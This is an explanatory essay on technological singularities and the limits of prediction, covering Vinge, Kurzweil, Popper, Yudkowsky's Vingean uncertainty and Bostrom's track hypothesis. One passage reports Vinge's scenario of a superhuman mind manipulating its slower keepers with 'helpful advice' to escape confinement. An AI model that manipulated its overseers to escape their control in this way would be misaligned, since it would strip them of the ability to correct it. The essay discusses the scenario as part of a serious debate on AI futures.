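# Technological singularities as limits of prediction: the AI, transhuman, virtual and escape-velocity variants

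## What a singularity is and how the word came to be used of technology

A technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technology changes so much that present models of the world no longer apply. Most accounts tie the change to superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the idea in the early 1980s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much wider readership with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

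Writers have used the word "singularity" for at least four things: a quantity that becomes infinite, a situation in which tiny causes have large effects, very fast change, and a limit on what anyone can foresee. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a quantity can grow very fast and still be easy to forecast. Prediction can also be hard without any growth, as when a coin is standing on its edge and could fall either way.

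### Infinity in mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops giving a usable value, for instance because it goes to infinity. A simple example relevant to growth is 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is 10. The table compares this formula with a quantity that starts at the same level and doubles every year.

| Year (t) | 1/(10 − t) | Doubling every year |
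|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 51.2 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 95.5 |
| 9.99 | 100 | 101.7 |
| 9.999 | 1,000 | 102.3 |
| 10 | no value | 102.4 |
| 20 | −0.1 | 104,858 |

For almost the whole decade, the quantity that doubles every year is far ahead. The quantity 1/(10 − t) overtakes it less than four days before the end of year 10 and then passes every finite level. Its first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, the next one and a quarter, and the infinite series of these intervals adds up to exactly ten years. Steady doubling takes a year each time, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely many years. Past year 10, 1/(10 − t) is negative, which makes no sense for a population or a stock of knowledge.

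Exponential growth never produces a mathematical singularity, because the growing quantity is finite at every date. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, therefore does not imply one. Even "double exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, stays finite.

Growth that feeds on itself more strongly than exponential growth would produce a singularity. Sandberg discusses the equation X′ = gX^φ in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Suppose X is 1 today and g is 0.05, so knowledge initially grows at 5 percent a year. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential and X reaches about 22,000 after 200 years. If φ is 0.5, X reaches only 36 in that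 time. If φ is above 1, X becomes infinite at the time 1/(g(φ − 1)), which is year 200 for φ = 1.1 and year 20 for φ = 2. A modest change in φ can therefore determine whether X becomes infinite at a finite time, and nobody has measured φ well enough to know whether it would.

Some economists reject values above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible and, they hold, a plausible model must exclude it. Sandberg replies that a model can describe growth accurately for a long time and fail only near the end, when some factor it leaves out becomes dominant. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 set of replies to Vinge, noted that "a simple resistive term" is enough to remove the infinity. For example, changing X′ = X² to X′ = X² − 0.001X³ gives a curve that follows 1/(10 − t) closely for nearly ten years and then levels off at 1,000. Sandberg finds that few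 people, if any, think literally infinite progress is plausible. On this reading, an infinity in a growth model indicates that the model will stop working by about that date, but gives no information about what comes next.

### Singularities and horizons in physics

Physicists use the word in a similar way. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a massive enough star collapses under its own weight to a point where the equations give infinite density. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory fails there, and expect a quantum theory of gravity to replace it.

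A black hole also has an event horizon, the surface around it from within which nothing can escape, including light. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the horizon lies about three kilometres from the centre. Outside observers cannot see past it, but general relativity still works there and reaches its limit only at the singularity. Density and gravity are finite at the horizon, and physicists can calculate what a traveller would meet after crossing it, even though the traveller could never report back.

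Writers on technology often use the word "singularity" but describe an event horizon. *The technological singularity definition* (2016) explains the supposed break in history by pointing out that no one outside a black hole can see into it. Chace (2015), in *Two Singularities*, writes that the term came from mathematics and physics, then gives its central idea as "an event horizon beyond which the future becomes un-knowable."

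The black hole analogy fits technology only loosely. A black hole's horizon hides its interior from anyone who stays outside, but people who live long enough will see the future. A limit on forecasting also depends on the forecaster. *Re: Black Goo*, a 1997 mailing-list message, argued that if "singularity" means the date past which prediction becomes meaningless, then it disappears for anyone who can make one meaningful prediction beyond it. The message proposed calling the limit "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the runaway change itself, but few people adopted the proposal.

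### From Maxwell to Kurzweil

The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell connected singular points with failed prediction long before anyone applied the word to technology. His *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, delivered in Cambridge in February 1873, distinguished stable systems from unstable ones. An infinitely small change makes only an infinitely small difference to a stable system, but in an unstable system such a change can make a finite difference within a finite time, so approximate knowledge of the present is not enough to predict the outcome. Maxwell's examples of singular points include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, the spark that sets a forest alight and "the little word which sets the world a fighting."

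"Singularity" here means instability. Instability creates a prediction horizon, the time beyond which forecasts made now carry little or no information. For example, if an error in measuring the present doubles every day, then after about 20 days an error of one part in a million is as large as the thing measured. Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the horizon by only about ten days.

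Maxwell argued that singular points are isolated and form "no appreciable fraction" of the course of a life, so they do not make the world unpredictable in general. Between them, a forecaster can still use statistics to predict how crowds will behave, and can predict what people of settled character will do from their character. *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from the futurist publisher Transpolitica, presents Maxwell as a forerunner of the modern idea. The two ideas are similar, but evidence of influence is lacking. The reading list in Vinge's 2005 talk on the subject includes many precursors but not Maxwell. Maxwell was also describing something common, such as a rock about to fall, whereas later writers had in mind a single turning point for the whole species.

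The next step came in an obituary of John von Neumann, who did fundamental work in quantum theory, game theory and computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race," after which human affairs could not go on as before. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase of a single conversation. In a letter of December 1957 to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the first draft of the obituary as "written in haste." Later writers tend to treat the wording as a more exact record than it is. Transpolitica, for example, drops the opening about a conversation and prints the rest as von Neumann's own words.

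"Essential singularity" is a technical term that both men knew well. It means a point where a function behaves worse than 1/x does at zero. The standard example is e^(1/x), which grows towards infinity as x approaches zero from the positive side and shrinks towards zero as x approaches from the negative side. Its value is about 22,000 at x = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at x = −0.1. Ulam does not explain the phrase, and von Neumann may have used it loosely. The sentence describes rapid change and a break in the way people live. It contains no claim that life after the break is unknowable, and no mention of thinking machines.

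Ulam does discuss von Neumann's forecasting a page later, where he writes that von Neumann's detailed knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation." In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined, and a singularity is a point where the extension fails. Ulam calls most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War "amazingly correct," but von Neumann's fear that another calamity would follow almost at once proved wrong.

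Vinge made the failure of prediction central to the idea. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he dates his first use of "technological singularity" to a 1982 panel discussion. The dictionary's earliest printed example is his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. There he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as "impenetrable" as the tangled space-time at the centre of a black hole. The physical singularity lies at the centre, but impenetrability to outside observers is a property of the horizon, so the earliest printed example already confuses the two. Vinge's immediate concern was a practical problem for novelists. He complained that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between to keep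 the world intelligible.

Ten years later Vinge gave the idea its best-known statement at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined the event as a point where "our old models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described an "exponential runaway", in which progress accelerates because greater-than-human minds are driving it. He thought von Neumann, by contrast, had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed."

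Vinge's wording on how far prediction would fail softened over time. The image of impenetrability in the 1983 column suggests strong unpredictability, the claim that nothing useful can be known in advance about the world after a singularity. Replying to critics in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced the thesis to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. This is weak unpredictability, the claim that the world after a singularity is harder to understand in advance than past changes were, but that some forecasting is still possible. Vinge (2005) kept to the weaker version in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. He explained that the mathematical analogy was to a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes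 infinite," and that the physical analogy was to a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is less predictable than what came before.

Kurzweil shifted the emphasis to speed. *The Singularity Is Near* describes a future period, rather than a point, in which "the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth stays finite and contains no mathematical break; it only looks like a rupture to people with today's unaided minds. He extrapolated smooth growth curves to predict dates, whereas Vinge had seen the singularity as a barrier to prediction.

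After 2005 the meaning loosened further. Singularity University, a teaching organisation that began offering courses in 2008, uses the word for what happens when a fast-improving product, such as digital photography, disrupts an industry. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) lists competing definitions. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, notes that people have used the term inconsistently and that it is now seldom used by researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

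### Competing classifications

Several authors have tried to classify the meanings of "singularity", and their lists are fairly similar. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the Australian writer Damien Broderick reports three varieties that Sandberg had distinguished, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes three of his own. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) later described three schools of thought in a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog.

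| Classification | Pace of change | Minds beyond the human | Limit on foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, as Broderick reports him | Inflexion point | Transcension | Prediction horizon |
| Bostrom | Verticality | Superintelligence | Unpredictability |
| Yudkowsky | Accelerating change | Intelligence explosion | Event horizon |

The match is closest in the last column. In the first column, Sandberg's inflexion point is the moment when progress is fastest and begins to slow, while Bostrom's verticality is progress so fast that its graph is nearly vertical. In the second column, transcension means that people become something completely different, either through enhancement or by becoming software. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which intelligent systems build more intelligent successors, which do the same faster. In a later overview, Sandberg lists nine meanings, among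 them a crisis brought on by growing complexity, and then finds three main groups close to Yudkowsky's.

Bostrom used his list to ask whether unpredictability is part of what "singularity" means. If progress became nearly vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people had foreseen the result quite well, we could say either that a singularity had occurred and Vinge had misdescribed it, or that none had occurred. Bostrom called the question "purely verbal" but thought it needed an answer, because without one people talk past each other. He preferred to leave unpredictability out of the definition.

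Yudkowsky argues that the core claims of the three schools support one another but their stronger claims conflict. The core claims are that change feeds on itself, that minds smarter than human ones would make the future very strange, and that such minds could improve themselves further. The strong claim of the accelerating-change school is that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say with fair precision when AI will arrive. The event-horizon school's is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, which rules out any forecast for the period after it appears. The intelligence-explosion school's is that progress leaves the old curve and speeds up sharply once machines do the research. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 therefore contradicts the strong claims of both other schools.

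This conflict largely explains why so many people in a movement that defines its subject as unpredictable make forecasts about it. Many of them belong to the school of accelerating change, which uses the same word as Vinge but has never taken it to mean a limit on prediction.

### The four variants and Vinge's four routes

The classifications above sort singularities by what happens to the pace of change or to foresight. They can also be sorted by the technology that is supposed to bring the change about, which gives four variants. No single author is known to have originated this list, and it is best taken as a convenient grouping.

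In the AI variant, people build a machine that can design better machines, and each generation produces the next one faster. The expected result is an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence.

The transhuman variant relies on intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence by biological means or by coupling brains closely to computers. The enhanced people then work on further enhancements.

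The virtual variant depends on uploading, which means copying a brain's working structure into software that then runs as a mind. Uploaded minds could think faster on faster hardware. They could also be copied, so growth in the number of minds would no longer depend on birth and upbringing.

The threshold in the escape-velocity variant is longevity escape velocity, the rate of medical progress that adds at least one year to people's remaining life expectancy each year, so that they no longer get closer to their expected date of death as they age.

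Vinge's 1993 paper lists four routes to superhuman intelligence, which only partly match the four variants in this report: computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than humans; large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users; links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent; and biological improvement of the human intellect. The first route is the AI variant, and the third and fourth together make up the transhuman variant. The second has no corresponding variant. It falls somewhere between AI and intelligence amplification, because Vinge counts the users as part of the network.

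Vinge originally held that the first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware. A note in a later annotated reprint of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) adds that the biological route also depends on it indirectly. All four routes are therefore vulnerable if hardware progress stalls. Vinge did not much mind which came first. He had already written in his *Omni* column that whether the work was "cast in silicon or DNA" would make little difference to the final result.

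Uploading is not one of the four routes, nor is it in the longer list of paths in Vinge's 2005 talk. Other writers brought it into the discussion. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that if AI software proved very hard to write, the first weak superintelligences might be uploaded human brains running at high speed.

Vinge's routes also leave out longer life, since his biological route concerns intellect, not lifespan. Kurzweil is one of the people who connected longer life with the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of such hopes, quotes him telling an audience at the South by Southwest festival that people will reach "longevity 'escape velocity'." Of the four variants, this one fits the word "singularity" least well. Nothing in it has to become infinite at a finite date, and a world of very long-lived people with ordinary minds would lack the greater-than-human intelligence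 that Vinge thought essential. It does have a threshold, though, past which a familiar model, the life table, fails. Actuaries use life tables to estimate how many years a person of a given age has left, on the assumption that death rates at each age stay roughly as they are.

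## The case that forecasting fails once minds exceed ours

Most forecasts of society depend on the same kind of assumption as a life table. Someone who projects economic growth or the price of computing takes a regularity from the past and assumes that whatever produced it will continue. Vinge's case against forecasting beyond a singularity is that human thought produced these regularities, and that after a singularity human thought would no longer decide what happens. In steps, the argument runs:

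1. Forecasts of society extend past regularities, and they hold only while the causes of those regularities keep operating.
2. The main cause has been human minds, with their particular aims, abilities and speed of thought.
3. Once minds far greater than human ones exist, their decisions will set the main course of events.
4. Human beings cannot work out in advance what such minds will decide.
5. Forecasts that humans make before such minds exist therefore have no basis for the period after those minds take the lead.

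The first three premises show only that old patterns may stop. That happens often, and forecasters usually cope by studying the new cause. When a central bank gets a new governor, for example, they set aside what they knew about the predecessor and read the new governor's speeches. The fourth premise rules out this kind of study, so the argument depends mainly on it. It also drew the most objections in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), a collection of replies to Vinge.

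### Why greater minds would set the course of events

Vinge supports the second and third premises with a comparison from evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because the only test of a new trait is whether its owners survive. Humans can ask "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. In a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death, Vinge said that even Stone Age hunters must have seemed unnaturally quick and adaptable to the animals around them. He expected a greater-than-human mind to have a similar advantage over people.

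People might still keep such minds as tools, in which case human aims would continue to shape events and the third premise would be only partly true. Vinge thought this unlikely. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. He argued that over some years of thinking, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He also expected that any built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable, so competition would favour machines with looser rules. The third premise depends on these conjectures about engineering and politics.

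### The goldfish

Vinge supported the fourth premise with an analogy. In *Vernor Vinge*, a Lightspeed interview, he imagined bringing Mark Twain into the twenty-first century by time machine. Twain would understand an explanation of the modern world within a day or two and would probably enjoy himself, but no such explanation would mean anything to a goldfish.

Twain could not have foreseen the modern world, but he could have understood an account of it. Vinge thought the same was true of all earlier inventions, whose consequences surprised people but made sense to them afterwards. A goldfish could not understand the account at all, and Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to put people in the goldfish's position because, as he put it in a 2001 remark quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, "the creative impetus would not be from us."

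Whether people would resemble Twain or the goldfish depends on what sort of greater mind appears. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. He doubted that a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. A weakly superhuman mind would leave people roughly in Twain's position, because its discoveries would come too fast for anyone to foresee but a patient teacher could explain them later. The goldfish comparison applies only if the mind is strongly superhuman. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence described the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would produce the best guesses about the world after a singularity.

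His evidence that minds can differ this much is the difference between people and other animals. That gap is real, but it does not establish that there is another gap above humans. Humans may already have crossed a threshold, such as language, beyond which a mind can follow any explanation if it has enough time. The analogy with animals does not rule this out, and in 1998 Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against it.

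In interviews, Vinge nevertheless continued to describe the future after the singularity as largely unpredictable. He told *Wired* in 1995 that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point," in a passage reproduced by Elon University. In 2003 he told Blaschke that the later world was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity." The phrase "on our side" leaves room for a point the roboticist Hans Moravec had made to him in 1982, that the change would be perfectly intelligible to anyone whose own mind grew along with it. Moravec intended to "ride that curve," and Vinge came to accept his point. It doesn't help forecasters much today, because a person who will understand the world of 2080 after years of enhancement cannot write down that understanding now.

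### The opaque wall

Vinge first met the problem as a novelist. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology could do, and by his account in the 1993 essay they increasingly "felt an opaque wall across the future." They had once set their strangest ideas millions of years ahead, but now even their most careful extrapolations soon led to things they could not know. Galactic empires lay beyond this wall, and later even empires confined to the solar system did. Vinge told Blaschke that this saddened him, because he liked writing about such empires and neither he nor his readers were post-human.

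Writers found ways around the wall by keeping greater minds out of the story. One is the intervening war in Vinge's *Omni* column. Another is to keep superhuman characters offstage. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky*, Vinge divided the galaxy into zones and made superhuman intelligence impossible in some of them, which he called "a magical assumption" in an interview with Lightspeed. He considered Charles Stross's *Accelerando* the most courageous attempt to go through the wall. The novel runs from about the 2010s to the 2070s, and Vinge recalled Stross saying that by the end of the book he was no longer seriously claiming to describe what such a world would be like.

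Novelists' experience is good evidence for one part of the fourth premise. A novel has to contain its characters' plans and conversation, and an author cannot write a plan cleverer than any the author can think of. A forecaster often needs much less detail and can, for example, predict that a brilliant general will win a war without knowing the general's orders. Forecasters therefore cannot describe in detail what greater minds will do, but they may still be able to predict the results.

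### Popper and the growth of knowledge

A second line of support comes from a philosopher who was not writing about superintelligence. Karl Popper's target was historicism, his name for theories that claim to discover laws of history and to predict its course from them. Marx's theory, in which capitalism must break down and give way to socialism, was a leading example. Popper summarised his refutation in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). As McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets it out, it has five steps:

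1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. Historicism therefore fails in its basic aim.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper briefly defends this step by arguing that if people could say today what they will discover tomorrow, they would already have discovered it. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had a clear idea of what it was and how it would work, it would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

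Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof, and he published a longer one in *The Open Universe* (1982). It aimed to show that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine," can predict its own future results by scientific methods. For example, a machine that reports today the answer it would reach tomorrow has to do tomorrow's calculation today, so the answer is no longer a future result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry, Popper inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

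McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population and resource trends he could observe. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births. McDonough finds a further difficulty in Marx's case. By publishing an account of capitalism's weaknesses, Marx gave capitalists the means to correct them, so his forecast added to the knowledge that determined whether it came true. Anyone who publishes a forecast about a superintelligence faces the same difficulty, because the superintelligence could read it.

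Popper's argument applies to 1857 just as well as to 2057. It can't show that nothing about the future can be known, because people have made successful forecasts in every period. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people in the early twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a set. They knew that a discovery was coming and roughly what it would do.

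The same article contains a more basic objection. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge nobody has yet, so it is trivially true that nobody has it. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, logic alone cannot show that there will be important new discoveries. There are good empirical grounds to expect them, and the article's author would bet on them too. The objection therefore undermines Popper's claim to a purely logical refutation but has little effect on the practical conclusion.

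Popper claimed less than the third step seems to. According to naimisha_forest, he held that the argument rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the events in question. He also accepted conditional predictions, such as "if X happens, then Y will happen." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he thought unconditional long-range forecasts were possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is close to being such a system. Popper rejected such forecasts for human society, which has none of these properties.

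With these limits, Popper's argument gives every period a prediction horizon but doesn't single out any date. To support Vinge, it needs an extra premise, that greater minds would speed up the growth of knowledge. Suppose forecasts about some industry usually hold for 20 years, because enough unforeseen discoveries take that long to accumulate. If research became a hundred times faster, the same number of discoveries would arrive in about ten weeks. Vinge's "exponential runaway" would be a change of this sort. He wrote that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably come within the next century. If research instead had to wait for slow experiments or for factories to be built, the horizon would shrink much less, and a world with superintelligence would be hard to forecast for the same reasons as the present one.

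The longer proof has another limitation, which favours Vinge. It applies to predictors that try to predict themselves, and leaves open whether a more capable outsider could do better. A superintelligence might be able to predict what human scientists will discover over the next fifty years, but human scientists could not predict the superintelligence in the same way, because they would be less capable than it.

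### Vingean uncertainty

Yudkowsky's argument for the fourth premise, which he calls Vingean uncertainty after Vinge, is more exact than the goldfish comparison and doesn't depend on Popper's claims about discovery. Suppose a club chess player could always predict which move a grandmaster would choose. The club player could then play that move in every position, and would therefore play as well as the grandmaster. So anyone weaker than the grandmaster must fail to predict some of the grandmaster's moves.

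Yudkowsky has used the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers were much weaker players than their machine, so they could not have predicted all its moves from their own understanding of chess. They could have found its moves by running a second copy of the program, but the skill would then have come from the program, and nobody can run a copy of a machine that does not exist yet.

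The argument requires only a difference in skill. Amateurs can still understand a stronger player's moves, and grandmasters write books explaining theirs. Amateurs can also predict many of the moves, because some are nearly forced, such as capturing a piece that has just taken one of the player's own. But small chances of error compound quickly. A forecaster with a 90 percent chance of guessing each move, independently of the others, has only about a 1.5 percent chance of guessing 40 in a row.

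The result of the game is much easier to forecast. Chess organisations rate players with the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings gives an expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Rating gap (d) | Expected score of the stronger player | Expected points from 100 games |
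|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 76 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 99 |

A chess grandmaster rated 2,500 can expect to score about 91 points in a hundred games against a strong club player rated 2,100, with a draw counting as half a point. If the gap were 800 points instead of 400, the weaker player could expect about one point in a hundred games. As the gap grows, a club player watching finds the winner's moves harder to predict but the result easier to predict. Greater intelligence can therefore make actions harder to forecast while making outcomes easier to forecast.

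Forecasting the result of a chess game relies on information that may be missing for a superintelligence. An onlooker knows that both players want to win. If the stronger player were trying to lose, the same 800-point gap would make that player almost certain to lose. The onlooker also knows the size of the gap, because ratings are based on earlier games, and a mind that nobody has built yet has no such record. A forecaster who knows only that such a mind is very capable can therefore predict that it will probably get what it wants, but not what it will want.

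There could also be more than one mind greater than ours. If two of them are equally able and want incompatible things, each has an expected score of 0.5. A human onlooker could then predict neither the moves nor the result, even knowing fully what both sides wanted.

### Means, ends and dates

The chess example separates forecasts of means from forecasts of ends, which Vinge's "unknowable" does not distinguish. Means are the particular steps a mind takes, including the inventions it uses. Ends are its aims and, where it is strong enough to achieve them, the resulting state of the world. A third kind of forecast concerns dates, especially when greater minds will first appear. The three arguments differ in which of these kinds of forecast they rule out.

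| Argument | Means | Ends | Date of the first greater mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish comparison | Yes | Yes, if the aims are also beyond human understanding | No |
| Popper's argument | Yes, where they depend on new discoveries | Only where new discoveries would change the aims | Yes, where it depends on a discovery still to be made |
| Vingean uncertainty | Yes, as a complete sequence of steps | No, but the forecaster must learn them some other way | No |

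All three arguments count against detailed forecasts of how a superintelligence would achieve its goals. Anyone who describes in detail the machines it will build in 2060 is in effect claiming to have made its discoveries already. Whether the arguments also count against forecasts of the goals themselves depends on how far the goldfish comparison holds. A goldfish has no idea what a person wants from a mortgage, but a dog can often tell that its owner wants to go out. People might likewise understand some of a greater mind's aims, especially if people had chosen those aims.

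Vinge treated the date of the event as predictable and put it between 2005 and 2030. This is consistent with the goldfish comparison, because human minds would still be running the world until then, but it fits badly with Popper's argument. Vinge based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Popper insisted that a trend is not a law, since it can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Vinge later told Lightspeed, in a similar caution, that Moore's law is an observation about the past that people have turned into an extrapolation about the future. He also warned against mathematical models that people keep using because they "give such definite answers."

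Of the three, only the goldfish comparison, taken literally, would rule out every forecast about the world after a singularity. It also has the weakest support, because it rests on analogy alone. Vinge did not take it literally himself, since his 1993 essay makes several predictions about that world. He expected, for example, that strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and that parts of a mind could be copied and merged.

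## The case that much can still be predicted

The fullest set of objections to Vinge dates from 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept of the singularity. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to all of them. A two-week open discussion followed in September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group with high hopes for technology. Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity usually ranged too widely to test any one claim. Vinge noticed that earlier critics had mostly doubted that machines could ever match human minds, while these critics mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

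### What counts as a prediction

Part of the dispute was about how informative a prediction must be. The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and noted that most predictions concern uncertain events. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified giving Clinton a very high probability of winning. For Nielsen, people can predict something whenever they have grounds for giving the possible outcomes unequal probabilities, even if they can only rule out a few.

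In *Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 thread on the Extropians list, Dan Clemmensen defended strong unpredictability, arguing that nobody can assign a probability to any physically possible action of a superintelligence. Hanson replied that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, though other people can. Clemmensen answered that he could look that up or ask an expert. His answer has some force because physicists have well-tested theories to start from, while nobody has a tested theory of superintelligence.

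But Clemmensen's position is hard to hold consistently. If no probabilities are justified, nobody can say that a superintelligence is more likely to transform the world than to leave it alone, yet people talk about a singularity because they expect the transformation. The position would also mean that no forecasting method is better than Mitchell Porter's. Porter told the list that he had found out what would happen by writing down the possibilities and flipping a coin.

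Another message in the thread distinguished predicting an outcome from imagining the possibilities. People in 1798 could not have predicted the world of 1898, and science-fiction writers usually get the future wrong, but a writer is in trouble only when unable to project anything at all. The message treated Vinge's "opaque wall" as a failure of imagination in this sense. In its view, people could predict some boundary conditions for a world with superintelligence and imagine many possibilities within them.

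### Bostrom's track hypothesis

Clemmensen had a better objection to a paper in which Hanson derived mathematical predictions about behaviour after a singularity. The paper, Clemmensen wrote, started from reasonable but unsupported assumptions about the superintelligence's structure and motives. Bostrom's comment for the symposium proposed a way to find out what a superintelligence would want, which was to look at the people who build it. In steps, his argument runs:

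1. People will create the first superintelligence, or will turn into it, so they should be able to influence its values.
2. A superintelligence will not change its most fundamental values.
3. Its technology will let it make the world conform to those values.
4. Only a fairly small number of values are plausible, namely those that many of the most influential people are likely to hold at the time.
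5. The world will therefore probably settle into one of a small number of end states, each containing as much as possible of one such value.

Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because events, once they started down one of these tracks, would continue to its end. If the dominant value was pleasure, for example, the superintelligence would gradually, or perhaps very quickly, arrange the matter within its reach into whatever structures produce the most pleasure.

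He also predicted that the superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This conflicts with Vinge's suggestion that we see no alien civilisations because those past their own singularity are too strange for us to interact with. He further predicted that if several independent agents competed, economic reasoning could be used to predict some of their behaviour. Economists can often forecast that a firm will respond to a higher price without knowing anything about the people who run it.

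Bostrom admitted that even someone who knew which value would win might not know much about the resulting world. It could be very hard to calculate which physical structure contains the most pleasure, and impossible to imagine what living in such a world would feel like. He accepted that posthumans might in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but denied that this would prevent useful predictions about their behavior.

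The first step is the weakest. Bostrom recognised that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody intended, but treated this as the result of a serious mistake. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. If builders cannot reliably give a machine the values they choose, they might build one by accident. The list of possible end states would then no longer be short, because it would have to include all such accidents.

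The hypothesis also requires one set of values to prevail. Two powers of similar strength might agree on a compromise that neither would have chosen. The hypothesis works best for values that can be maximised, such as pleasure. Many people mainly want others to keep promises or to leave them alone, and no single arrangement of matter is best for satisfying those wishes. The track hypothesis is therefore a conditional forecast of roughly where a superintelligence would take the world if its makers succeeded in setting its values and it had no equal.

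In his replies, Vinge raised the possibility of "styles of cognition" radically different from human ones, and Hanson granted it. This possibility matters less to Bostrom's argument than to attempts to predict a superintelligence's methods, because an unfamiliar way of thinking could still serve a familiar aim. A chess program, for example, works quite differently from a human player but is designed to win the same game.

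### Limits that apply to any mind

Nielsen argued mainly against two views. The first is that nobody can make predictions past the arrival of dominant AI. The second, which he called the "Defeatist Hypothesis", is that prediction is pointless because new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow. Nielsen replied to the second that even if technology will do this, people still have a great deal to find out about what those laws allow.

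His best example came from quantum mechanics. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. This limit on all future technology could therefore have been worked out more than half a century earlier. Relativity supplies a similar limit. Anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no mind will ever do either.

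Mathematics also sets limits. Nielsen mentioned a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, in which the task is to find the output of a logic circuit from a short description of it. The circuit itself can be enormous. A description that uses 100-bit labels for the parts can specify a circuit with 2^100 parts, or about 10^30. A computer that worked through a billion billion parts per second would need about 40,000 years, and every extra bit in the labels doubles the time. Computer scientists have proved that no method for conventional computers, including any that a superintelligence might devise, avoids this kind of growth in the worst cases.

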